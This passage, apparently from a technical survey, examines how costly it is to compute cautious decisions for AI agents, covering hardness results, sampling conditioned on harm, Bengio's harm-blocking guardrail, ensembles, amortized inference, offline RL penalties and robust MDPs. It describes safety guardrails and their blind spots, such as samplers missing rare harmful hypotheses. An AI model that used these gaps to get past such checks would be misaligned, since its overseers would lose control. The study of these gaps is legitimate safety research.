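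Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard, even if the estimate may be wrong by almost 1/2. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 0.49, the probability that the first coin is heads given that the final node is true. One could then fix that coin as heads if the estimate is above 1/2 and as tails otherwise, add this to the observations, and repeat for the next coin. An impossible outcome gets an estimate below 1/2, so the procedure never picks one. If a satisfying assignment exists, the procedure has found one after the last coin.

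Both M_β and the set defined by α rank hypotheses by weight, and even the top-ranked hypothesis can be intractable to find. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves this for the most probable assignment in a belief network, even when the network's description grows only linearly with the number of variables.

Liu studies the decision itself, in a setting where the states, actions and payoffs are few and fixed. The agent receives a signal from a program that it can read and run, but it isn't given the probability of each signal in each state. Liu proves that, unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds the Bayes-optimal action. The proof assumes P ≠ PP, where PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The result holds even when the program can produce only two signals.

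Accepting a good action instead of the best one doesn't make the problem much easier. For example, if two states are equally likely and an agent earns 1 for matching the state and 0.5 otherwise, the agent can ignore the signal and always get at least half of the best possible payoff. By Liu's theorem, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 51% of that payoff after every signal, unless P = NP.

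Sampling becomes tractable if the number of possible signals grows at most polynomially and the guarantee only has to hold on average over signals, with a small probability of failure. Liu's method runs the program N times in each state and records the signals. When the real signal arrives, the agent counts how often each state produced it and picks the action with the highest payoff according to those frequencies. In the matching problem with ten possible signals, Liu's bound shows that about 1,900 runs per state are enough to get 90% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence. With a million possible signals, the bound rises to about 120 million runs per state.

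A guarantee that holds only on average over signals is weak for a cautious agent, because a warning of disaster may well be a rare signal. Liu's method returns a default action for any signal that never appeared in the N runs. Designers could make waiting the default, but this would not help when a signal appeared once or twice and gave misleading frequencies.

### Why averages are cheap and worst cases are not

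Monte Carlo methods replace the sum over all hypotheses with random draws from the posterior, most commonly obtained by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A chain starts at some hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as flipping one digit of a hidden string. It accepts any change that raises w(h) · P_h(D), and accepts a change that lowers it with probability equal to the new value divided by the old. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the chain visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior weight.

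MCMC needs no training before deployment, but the agent must run the chain again, or update its draws, whenever new data arrive. The chain can also take an extremely long time to move between two groups of plausible hypotheses if every route between them passes through implausible ones.

Averages are easy to estimate from independent draws. In the earlier table of harm forecasts, the posterior predictive probability of harm was about 0.012. An estimate from 10,000 draws is typically off by about 0.001. The required number of draws depends on how much the forecasts vary, not on whether there are three hypotheses or 10³⁰. Leaving out a hypothesis of weight p changes an average probability by at most p, but this limit doesn't apply to the maximum. If the draws miss hypothesis C, the highest forecast of harm is 0.02 instead of 0.9.

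The probability that n independent draws all miss a hypothesis of weight p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so about 3/p draws give a 95% chance of drawing the hypothesis at least once. That is 300 draws for C, which has a weight of 0.01, and 60,000 for a hypothesis at the threshold of 0.00005 from the guardrail example. If 18,000 hypotheses each have about that threshold weight, a 95% chance of drawing all of them takes about 256,000 draws. An MCMC chain needs more steps because its successive positions are correlated.

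The agent can reuse the draws for every action, since the posterior doesn't depend on which one it is considering. It still has to compute 60,000 forecasts for each check, or 15 million over the 250 checks in a full episode of the ten-action experiment.

Estimating an average also takes many samples when an unlikely hypothesis predicts a large loss. In the example where acting has a reward of −300 under C, a sample of 100 draws misses C 37% of the time, and the agent then estimates the reward of acting as 10. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that becomes cautious because it considers a large negative reward possible, although the true environment never gives one. If that agent sampled its hypotheses, its caution would also depend on whether the draws included the rare ones that predict this reward.

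### Sampling that leans toward harm

Most draws from the posterior are hypotheses that predict little harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes sampling from the posterior conditional on harm. In effect, the agent supposes that the action has caused harm and draws hypotheses that would explain it. The chance of drawing a hypothesis is then proportional to its weight times the probability of harm it predicts, which raises C's share of the draws from 1% to 77%.

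The gain is larger for rarer hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.00005 predicts harm with probability 0.9, and the others together contribute 0.001 to the average probability of harm. Sampling conditional on harm cuts the number of draws needed to find that hypothesis from 60,000 to about 70. But producing these draws is also an inference problem, and the hardness results apply to it.

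To find the most cautious hypothesis, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low or annealed temperature. One way to do this is to raise each product to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. This leaves the products unchanged at T = 1 and squares them at T = 0.5, which brings C's share to 95%. As T approaches zero, the sampler settles on the hypothesis with the largest product, which is the cautious hypothesis in Proposition 3.3. A chain that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck because it rejects almost every move to a smaller product. Annealing starts at a high temperature, where the chain moves freely, and lowers it gradually.

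The stronger bound, Proposition 4.5, requires the highest forecast among all hypotheses in the set defined by α, and cooling can make the hypothesis with that forecast less likely to be drawn. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.5 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, while a second has weight 0.00005 and predicts it with probability 0.9. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.005 for the first and 0.000045 for the second, so the second gets 0.9% of the draws between them at T = 1 and less than 0.01% at T = 0.5. Raising only the harm probability to a power, and not the weight, avoids this. Cubing it gives the second hypothesis about 99% of the draws.

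The sampler must then discard hypotheses that are too improbable to belong to the set. This doesn't require the exact posterior, because the α test compares a hypothesis's weight only with the total weight of the hypotheses ranked above it. If the search has missed some of those, that total is too small and the sampler admits too many hypotheses. If the sampler misses a harmful hypothesis, no membership test can correct the omission.

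Sampling cannot prove that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. Bengio would prefer such a proof and mentions branch and bound, which his collaborator David Dalrymple proposes to explore. A branch-and-bound program divides the hypotheses into groups and computes an upper limit on weight times harm for each group. It discards every group whose limit is below the danger threshold and divides the others further. If no group is left, this proves that the action passes the test. However, the number of groups can grow exponentially, and the limits are useful only if the program can compute them without examining every hypothesis in a group.

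### Variational approximation and ensembles

Variational methods approximate the posterior by optimization instead of sampling. Designers choose a simple family of distributions, and an optimizer looks for the member closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. Drawing hypotheses from this approximation is quick, but in the standard version the optimizer has to run again when the data change.

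This measure of closeness barely penalizes an approximation for leaving out an improbable hypothesis. If the approximation drops a hypothesis of weight p and scales up the rest, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), which is about p for small p. Dropping C gives a divergence of about 0.01, and dropping a hypothesis of weight 0.00005 gives about 0.00005. The optimizer's other errors can easily hide such differences, even if the missing hypothesis is the only one that predicts a disaster.

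An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network serves as one hypothesis. All the training happens before deployment, so at each decision the agent only has to compute one forecast per network. According to *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent studies find that ensembles tend to give more accurate and better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than alternatives such as Bayesian methods.

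That is a good reason to use ensembles for averages, but a small ensemble contains very few hypotheses. Even if seven networks were independent draws from the posterior, the chance that any of them represented a hypothesis of weight 0.01 would be only 7%. In practice they aren't, because training favors whatever networks learn easily. Nothing in ordinary training favors μ_E, the altered copy of the true environment that the precedent theorem depends on, because μ_E fits past data no better than the original.

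Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use an ensemble with a rule called k-of-N. The agent draws N models and scores each policy by its average value in the k models where that policy does worst. With N = 300 and k = 3 in the earlier example, C has a 95% chance of being drawn at least once. A single draw of C lowers the value of acting to (−300 + 10 + 10)/3, or about −93, so the agent waits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extend the method to MDPs that continue indefinitely and prove that their algorithm is efficient and sound. The agent avoids searching the whole class because it considers only the models it has drawn, but this means it can guard against a rare hypothesis only if that hypothesis is drawn.

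### Amortized inference

Amortized inference does most of its computation before deployment. In a common version, a program repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it, and trains a network to assign that hypothesis a high probability given the data. The trained network then estimates the posterior for a new dataset in a single pass. *DCD-PFN* (2026) applies this to causal graphs, which show what causes what. There are 29,281 possible graphs without cycles for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so *DCD-PFN* starts with the smaller task of inferring each variable's Markov blanket, the group of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant for predicting it.

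The training loss in this version is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the hypothesis that generated the data. Unlike the usual variational objective, this loss is large when the network rules out a true hypothesis, but only if training includes such a case. If a hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.00005 for a certain kind of data, it is the true one in only one of 20,000 simulated datasets of that kind.

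Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, train one network that works for different priors, likelihoods and numbers of observations. It gives competitive approximations with much less computation per query than NUTS, a widely used form of MCMC, or variational inference run separately for each task. The output is a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak and so cannot represent a small, separate group of alarming hypotheses. Ko and Domke can improve the accuracy with importance sampling, which reweights draws to correct for the approximation over- or understating their probability, but a small sample can still miss that group.

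Generative flow networks suit hypotheses that consist of parts, such as graphs. The network builds a hypothesis one step at a time, for instance by adding one arrow after another. Training adjusts the probability of each step so that finished hypotheses come up in proportion to a score, here the product w(h) · P_h(D). One common training condition applies to every path of steps that leads to h:

Z · P(path) = w(h) · P_h(D) · Q(path | h)

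P(path) is the probability that the network follows the path, Z is a single number that the network learns, and Q divides each finished hypothesis's score among the paths that lead to it. Since Q sums to 1 over the paths that lead to a hypothesis h, adding up the equations for those paths shows that Z times the probability of generating h equals the score of h. A network that satisfies the condition for every path therefore samples from the exact posterior, and Z equals the denominator of Bayes' rule.

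At run time, each draw takes only one network pass per step. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) reports that reusing a trained policy in this way often explores the posterior much faster than MCMC and keeps the samples diverse. Designers can also use weight times harm as the score and give the network the proposed action as an input. The network then generates harmful hypotheses directly, which amortizes the search as well as the posterior.

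Researchers can test these networks on problems small enough to solve exactly. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for generative flow networks, includes tests on datasets of 100 samples from known networks and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and exact posteriors. Omitting a hypothesis of weight 0.00005 from an otherwise exact approximation adds less than 0.00002 to this divergence, so a good score gives little assurance about worst cases. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) identifies limits on what the usual samplers, whose next step depends only on the partly built object, can learn, and proposes an algorithm that also uses the path taken so far.

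Bengio thinks the most dangerous error an amortized sampler can make is to miss a plausible hypothesis. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal the gap, because the network almost never generates hypotheses to which it wrongly assigns low probability. Bengio suggests also training the network on hypotheses from a more exploratory generator and making sure it covers theories that people have already written down. The system could also use more computation for difficult decisions by drawing further samples or continuing to train, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved its network's first guess by searching ahead. This could uncover more hypotheses but would slow the decision.

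The more recent guardrail by Bengio and colleagues uses amortization without searching for the worst hypothesis. Its trained Predictor can estimate the probability of harm directly or by averaging over a few relevant statements that a learned Explainer proposes. The guardrail withholds an answer or blocks an action if the log-odds of harm after answering or acting exceed the log-odds of harm after abstaining by more than a set amount. If harm has probability 0.012 after the action and 0.001 after abstaining, the difference is about 2.5. Because these probabilities are posterior averages, Proposition 4.5 doesn't apply to them.

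### A pessimistic agent based on Q-learning

A Q-learning agent learns the value of actions without using complete hypotheses. For each state s and action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking a in s and acting well afterward. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Jamie Bernardi's pessimistic-agents code adapts this method to Cohen and Hutter's idea. It keeps a distribution over Q values to represent uncertainty due to limited data, and it uses a low quantile, a value that the true one is unlikely to fall below. In outline, an agent of this kind can work as follows:

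1. It updates its distribution for Q(s, a) after each step, using the observed reward and a cautious estimate of the next state's value.
2. For every action available in the current state, it computes the quantile at level 1 − β.
3. It takes the action with the highest quantile, or defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do clearly better.

Suppose each action either succeeds or fails, and the agent starts with a uniform distribution over each action's success rate. The first action has succeeded in all three attempts, and the second in 70 of 100. The first has the higher mean, 0.80 against 0.70, but at β = 0.95 the quantiles are about 0.47 and 0.62, so the agent chooses the second. The agent can learn during deployment, and each decision requires only one quantile per action.

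Quantiles are easier to estimate than worst cases because they depend on a group of bad hypotheses instead of a single one. For any given policy, the quantile at level 1 − β is never below the worst-case value over M_β, since the hypotheses outside M_β have total weight less than 1 − β. It can be much higher. If a million hypotheses have equal weight and one predicts disaster, M_β at β = 0.99 contains 99% of them and probably includes that one, which then determines the worst-case value but not the quantile.

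The agent still prefers familiar actions and, if it has a mentor, can still learn about better ones. The precedent theorem no longer applies, because a table of Q values contains no hypothesis that predicts zero reward after an unprecedented event. Suppose a machine breaks the third time someone restarts it in one day, and the agent has safely restarted it a hundred times, once a day. If the state doesn't record earlier restarts, the agent may assign a high quantile to the third restart as well.

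### Penalizing uncertainty in learned models

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without trying out actions in the real environment. In model-based versions, the policy practices in a learned model and can exploit the model's errors wherever the data are sparse. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, discourage this with an ensemble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of a penalized reward as

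r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u measures the uncertainty of the model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO works in four steps:

1. Train several networks on the dataset to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Generate imagined steps with these networks and compute u for each.
3. Subtract λu from each predicted reward.
4. Train a policy on the penalized rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

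If acting has a predicted reward of 10, u is 2 and λ is 3, the penalized reward is 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. The agent then waits if waiting has a predicted reward of 5 and no uncertainty. MOReL uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. When the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the model sends the agent to a terminal state with a large negative reward. Both methods do this work before deployment, so the agent only runs its policy network at each decision.

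Published accounts define u differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as disagreement between networks, which reflects a lack of data. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, u is the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts. If one network predicts that a robot will end up at 10 meters and another predicts 14 meters, each with a standard deviation of 1, the largest predicted deviation is 1, although the forecasts are 4 meters apart. For a fair coin toss, the networks can make identical predictions with a large deviation, so this second measure penalizes the agent for ordinary chance. The variance of the whole ensemble includes both disagreement and chance. In the robot example it is 5, of which 1 comes from predicted chance and 4 from disagreement.

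The penalty preserves one part of the original guarantee, a lower bound on value. By MOPO's theorem, the return in the penalized model is no higher than the policy's true return if λu is at least as large as the loss that model errors can cause. MOReL has a similar result. Neither method keeps the posterior or the bound on unprecedented events, and an ensemble does not ensure that λu is large enough, because its networks have zero disagreement when they all make the same mistake.

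More recent methods change how agents use the penalty, and some drop it. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes that the penalty needs careful tuning and may restrict exploration once the agent starts learning online. Its method, HiP3, still uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty, but it trains a range of policies from optimistic to pessimistic and selects among them based on the state during online learning. The agent can become less cautious in some states without retraining from scratch, but a fixed penalty no longer governs every decision.

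*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses no explicit penalty, but it relates the penalty in earlier methods to a worst case over models close to the learned one. In this interpretation, an imagined opponent may alter the model as long as the average difference along the policy's path stays within a limit. A suitable penalty replaces the search for the opponent's best choice. The models considered must be close to the learned one, but they need not be plausible under the posterior.

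## Choosing a set of models whose worst case is cheap to compute

Robust optimization computes the worst case exactly, rather than substituting an uncertainty penalty for it. It can do so because designers choose the ambiguity set for its shape as well as its plausibility. If the true distribution lies in the set, the agent's expected return is at least the worst-case value it calculated. Many shapes allow a fast calculation for a single decision, but essentially only one family does for long sequences of decisions.

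### Reweighting the posterior

Suppose an action has expected payoff R(h) under each hypothesis h, whose posterior weight is w(h). An imagined opponent may replace these weights with others, p(h), as long as the new weights stay close to the old ones. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a version that measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

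KL(p‖w) = Σ_h p(h) · ln( p(h) / w(h) ) ≤ ε

The radius ε sets the amount of caution. At ε = 0 the opponent cannot change anything, and the agent simply averages.

With a million hypotheses, the opponent has a million numbers to choose. Duality replaces this with a search over a single number λ > 0. For each λ, define the tilted weights

p_λ(h) = w(h) · e^(−R(h)/λ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ_h w(h) · e^(−R(h)/λ)

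Tilting shifts weight toward hypotheses with low payoffs, and a smaller λ shifts more of it. Inserting p_λ into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives an identity that holds for any weights p:

Σ_h p(h) R(h) + λ · KL(p‖w) = −λ ln Z(λ) + λ · KL(p‖p_λ)

The last term is never negative, and KL(p‖w) is at most ε for every p in the set. Therefore

Σ_h p(h) R(h) ≥ −λ ln Z(λ) − λε

for every p in the set and every λ. The best of these lower bounds equals the worst-case value, because at the best λ the tilted weights lie exactly on the edge of the set and attain the bound. If the radius is so large that the opponent can put all the weight on the worst hypothesis, the bound approaches that hypothesis's payoff as λ goes to zero. The right side is concave in λ, so a simple line search finds its maximum.

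In the earlier three-hypothesis example, acting yields −300 under C, which has weight 0.01, and 10 under the other two. Waiting yields 5 under all three. The formula gives the following results.

| Radius ε | Best λ | Opponent's weight for C | Worst-case value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 786 | 0.0148 | 5.42 | Act |
| 0.01 | 306 | 0.0270 | 1.62 | Wait |

The agent switches to waiting at a radius of about 0.0016, where the opponent can raise the weight of C to 0.016.

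Any λ gives a valid lower bound, so an agent that runs out of time can stop the line search early and still have a conservative estimate. At ε = 0.01, a poor choice such as λ = 500 gives a bound of 0.72 instead of 1.62. Shapiro and colleagues show that for a small radius the worst case is roughly √(2ε) standard deviations below the mean, but this common shortcut doesn't guarantee a lower bound. In the example it gives 5.5 at the smaller radius and 2.5 at the larger one. The second figure is too optimistic because the standard deviation doesn't measure how lopsided the payoffs are.

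Unlike Cohen and Hutter's rule, the reweighting rule accounts for the size of a loss even when the hypothesis predicting it is improbable. If acting leads to a loss of a million under C, the worst-case value at ε = 0.001 falls to about −14,800. But a small radius doesn't protect the agent if C is true, since the opponent can give C a weight of at most 0.027 even at ε = 0.01.

For the worst-case value to be guaranteed under the true hypothesis t, the set must include the distribution that puts all its weight on t. The divergence of that distribution from the posterior is ln(1/w(t | D)). The martingale bound on w(t | D) implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a radius of ln(1/(δ · w(t))) is always large enough, where w(t) is the prior weight of t. For δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.001, the radius is about 9.9, which lets the opponent put all its weight on any hypothesis with a posterior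 weight of at least 0.00005.

A one-variable formula can therefore give a guarantee as strong as the one from the set defined by α. Computing it still requires Z(λ), an average over the posterior, and at a large radius this average depends almost entirely on rare hypotheses with very bad payoffs. With the dual form, the agent no longer has to search over distributions, but it still has to find those hypotheses.

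### Worst cases around each hypothesis

Shapiro and colleagues' main proposal, Bayesian distributionally robust optimization, instead places the ambiguity around each member of a family of distributions P_θ. The agent has a posterior over θ, but even the best member may be somewhat wrong. For each θ, the opponent may therefore replace P_θ with any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler radius ε of it. The agent computes the worst case for each θ and averages the results over the posterior.

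This method handles a case that the β-pessimistic agent could not. In that case, there is a single hypothesis, under which acting yields 10 with probability 0.99 and −300 with probability 0.01. An opponent who can alter these probabilities within a radius of 0.01 lowers the value of acting to 1.62, by the same calculation as before, so the agent waits. However, the method averages over hypotheses, so an improbable hypothesis counts only in proportion to its weight.

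The calculation is nested because each θ needs its own λ. In their experiments, Shapiro and colleagues drew 100 values of θ from the posterior and 100 outcomes for each, 10,000 in all. Using the same λ for all θ avoids the nesting and is at least as cautious.

The radius is harder to choose. Making it large enough to include the true distribution requires an estimate of how far that distribution is from P_θ, and the data needed for that estimate grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shapiro and colleagues also try half that radius, and a much smaller one that only has to include some distribution under which the best decision for the observed data is optimal. In a stock-ordering problem with 20 observations of demand and a family of distributions that didn't include the true one, the three radii averaged 0.34, 0.17 and 0.03. The method did worse there than an ambiguity set built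 around the data using a Wasserstein distance, but better when the family did include the true distribution. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

### Sets built from a posterior

Bayesian distributionally robust optimization averages many worst cases, so no single distribution attains its value. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) presents two versions of a method that instead uses the posterior to build one ambiguity set and takes the worst case over it.

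The first set contains every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler radius ε of the posterior predictive. The one-variable dual applies, and the agent needs samples from only one distribution. But the dual fails for some common models. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the usual prior gives a heavy-tailed posterior predictive, so the exponential average in the dual is infinite. In such cases, Dellaporta and colleagues replace the posterior predictive with a finite sample, which makes the calculation possible but only approximates the original problem.

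The second set contains every distribution Q whose divergence from P_θ, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε. This looks harder, but for exponential families, which include the normal, exponential and Poisson distributions, Dellaporta and colleagues prove that

average of KL(Q‖P_θ) = KL(Q‖P̂) + G

where P̂ is one member of the family and G is a number that depends on the posterior but not on Q. The set is therefore an ordinary Kullback–Leibler ball around P̂ with radius ε − G, and it is empty if ε is below G. If payoffs are linear and the model is normal, the dual has a closed form. For a payoff with estimated mean m and standard deviation s, the worst-case mean is

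m − √(2(ε − G)) · s

With m = 10, s = 20 and ε − G = 0.02, this is 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, and the agent needs no samples to compute it.

The methods differ most in the size of the problem the solver must handle. In general, the number of variables grows with the number of samples for both of Dellaporta and colleagues' sets. For Bayesian distributionally robust optimization, it grows with the number of posterior samples times the number of outcomes per posterior sample. In Dellaporta and colleagues' portfolio experiment with 28 stocks, the second set needed no samples and was the fastest to solve, while Bayesian distributionally robust optimization used 900 sampled covariance matrices and the first set used 3,600 sampled returns.

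If the radius is large enough for the set to include the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. For the second set, Dellaporta and colleagues give the necessary radius as G plus the divergence of the true distribution from P̂. The agent doesn't know the true distribution, so it can only estimate that divergence.

### Planning ahead with a robust Bellman equation

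In a robust MDP, the planner knows the states, actions and rewards but has only a set of possible transition probabilities. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard way to solve it in 2005. The planner looks for values V(s) that satisfy

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ P(s,a)} Σ_{s'} p(s') · [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. Without the minimum, this is the equation that ordinary dynamic programming solves.

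To solve it, the planner starts with arbitrary values, inserts them on the right-hand side to compute new ones, and repeats. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.9, about 22 sweeps reduce the error tenfold, and acting on values within 0.01 of the correct ones gives a policy whose worst-case value is within 0.18 of the best.

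The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the opponent can choose the worst case separately for each state, or for each state and action. The planner can then assume A in one room and B in another. Planning with whole hypotheses failed because it did not allow this. For any fixed policy, the opponent now faces its own MDP, in which its actions are choices of transition probabilities, so dynamic programming works for the opponent for the same reason it works for the agent.

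Designers can make any list of MDP hypotheses rectangular by collecting, for each state and action, the next-state probabilities under every hypothesis. Suppose the list contains 20,000 hypotheses, each with 100 states and 10 actions. One sweep then takes 100 × 10 × 20,000 × 100, or two billion, multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The new set contains the old one, so its worst-case value cannot be higher. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the calculated value is still a lower bound on the true value.

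The bound may be too low, because the opponent can now combine forecasts that no single hypothesis makes. Cohen and Hutter's ε-optimal algorithm had the same defect when it picked the worst hypothesis anew at each step. An example from Grand-Clément makes it possible to measure the loss. An agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and acts once. In the first room, its best action pays 1 − p on average. In the second, it can accept 0 or take a gamble that pays 2p − 1. The unknown number p is the same in both rooms. If the agent gambles half the time in the second room, it averages

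½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. A rectangular set lets the opponent use p = 1 in the first room and p = 0 in the second, and the guaranteed payoff drops to zero.

Rectangularity for each state and action is stricter than rectangularity for each state alone. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors. With rectangularity for each state alone, the opponent has to settle the contents of both doors together before the agent draws its action at random, so an agent that tosses a coin finds the prize half the time. The stricter form lets the opponent set each door separately and make both empty. The agent then gains nothing by randomizing, but each minimum is easier to compute because it involves only one action. The stricter form also works with finite lists of forecasts like the one above, whereas rectangularity for each state alone requires a convex set, one that contains every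 mixture of its members, to ensure that the best policy depends only on the current state.

Other shapes generally cannot replace these two. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set, after adding all mixtures of its members, is rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. It also describes an exception for r-rectangular sets when the rewards are restricted.

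### An L1 example

Designers often limit the L1 distance from the estimated probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 10, 5 and 0. The expected next value is 6 + 1.5 + 0 = 7.5.

If the L1 budget is 0.4, the opponent can move 0.2 of probability, because each unit moved counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The most damaging move shifts all 0.2 from the best state to the worst.

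| Next state | Value | Estimated probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The worst-case expected value is 4 + 1.5 + 0 = 5.5. With a budget of 1.4, the opponent would move 0.7, taking 0.6 from the best state and the remaining 0.1 from the middle one. The value would then fall to 1.

This changes the plan if another action, whose effects are well known, leads to a state with value 6. An ordinary planner chooses the uncertain action because it values that action at 7.5, while a robust planner values it at only 5.5 and so chooses the known one.

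The algorithm only has to sort the states by value, and one sort per sweep is enough because all states and actions use the same order. The rest of the work takes about as long as a sweep of ordinary dynamic programming, which is around 100,000 multiplications with 100 states and 10 actions. For sets bounded by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the planner instead runs the one-variable search for each state and action.

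A standard concentration bound connects the budget to the amount of data. With three possible next states, 60 observations of an action give a budget of 0.4 at 95% confidence. In the example, the three states would have been observed 36, 18 and 6 times.

### Which sets allow fast planning

Good approximations are easy to compute for rectangular sets. Each sweep minimizes a linear function over each set, or solves a small max-min problem when the opponent chooses for each state. Both problems have efficient solutions for common convex shapes. The number of sweeps grows as γ approaches 1 because the planner has to look further ahead.

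The shape of the set matters more when the answer must be exact. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of states and actions and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* that such an algorithm exists for L1 sets at any fixed discount factor. They also give a better bound for L∞ sets, which limit the change in each single probability. Both results are for sets that are rectangular for each state and action.

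Their algorithm is policy iteration. It starts with any policy, computes its worst-case values, changes the action wherever another one does better against the opponent, and repeats until nothing changes. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

(number of states) × (number of actions) × ln(1 − γ) / ln γ

The last factor is about 22 for γ = 0.9 and about 460 for γ = 0.99. Each round also requires solving the opponent's problem for a fixed policy, which takes further iterations.

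The exact worst case is harder to compute for sets that limit Euclidean distance (L2). In the example with values 10, 5 and 0, an L2 budget of 0.1 lowers the expected value by 0.1 × √50, an irrational number. Asadi and colleagues show that comparing an exact worst-case value with a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a threshold. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for that problem, which has been open since 1976. A similar result holds for Lp distances with any whole number p above 1. An agent rarely needs the exact value, and value iteration can still approximate it to any desired accuracy.

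Designers sometimes want to verify a policy they already have. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that checking whether a fixed deterministic policy guarantees a given value takes polynomial time when the set of models is rectangular for each state and action and bounded by linear constraints. The proof turns the question into a robust linear program.

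Without rectangularity, the problem becomes NP-hard, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that their result covers both finding the best policy and evaluating a given one, even when the set is convex. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and co-authors, that uses a problem with no actions.

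The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit every place exactly once on a map of places connected by one-way roads. It is NP-complete. The places can be treated as states, with the opponent choosing the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of leaving each place add up to 1, as always, and the set of models also requires the probabilities of entering each place to add up to 1. The process starts at one place and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the opponent tries to keep it away for as long as possible.

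With n places, the entry condition limits the average time between visits to the starting place to at most n steps. Because of discounting, the opponent does best when every return to the start takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if a complete round trip exists. The worst-case total discounted reward is then 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it is higher if no such trip exists. For ten places and γ = 0.9, a worst-case reward of about 1.535 would prove that the round trip exists. A fast algorithm for computing worst-case rewards would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. The entry condition makes the set non-rectangular because it ties together the probabilities of leaving different places.

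*Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) restates a result that, without rectangularity, no polynomial-time algorithm can generally even approximate the best worst-case return to within a chosen error unless P = NP. But the hardness proofs don't cover every non-rectangular set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that one of these proofs uses many linear constraints at once, and it studies sets with a single limit on the total deviation across all states.

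Rectangularity also doesn't help with some other goals, such as minimizing regret, the gap between the agent's return and the return of the best policy for the true model. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing the largest possible regret is NP-hard even when the set is rectangular for each state and action. The best policy's return depends on the whole model, so the planner can't treat each state separately.

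### The percentile criterion and smaller sets

Designers often care about the probability that a guarantee holds, rather than the set of models it covers. The percentile criterion scores each policy by the highest y such that its expected return is at least y with posterior probability 1 − δ, and selects the policy with the highest score. In the three-hypothesis example, acting scores 10 at δ = 0.05 but −300 at δ = 0.005. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor showed in 2010 that optimizing this criterion is NP-hard in general, though some cases are tractable, such as when only the rewards are uncertain and their distribution is Gaussian.

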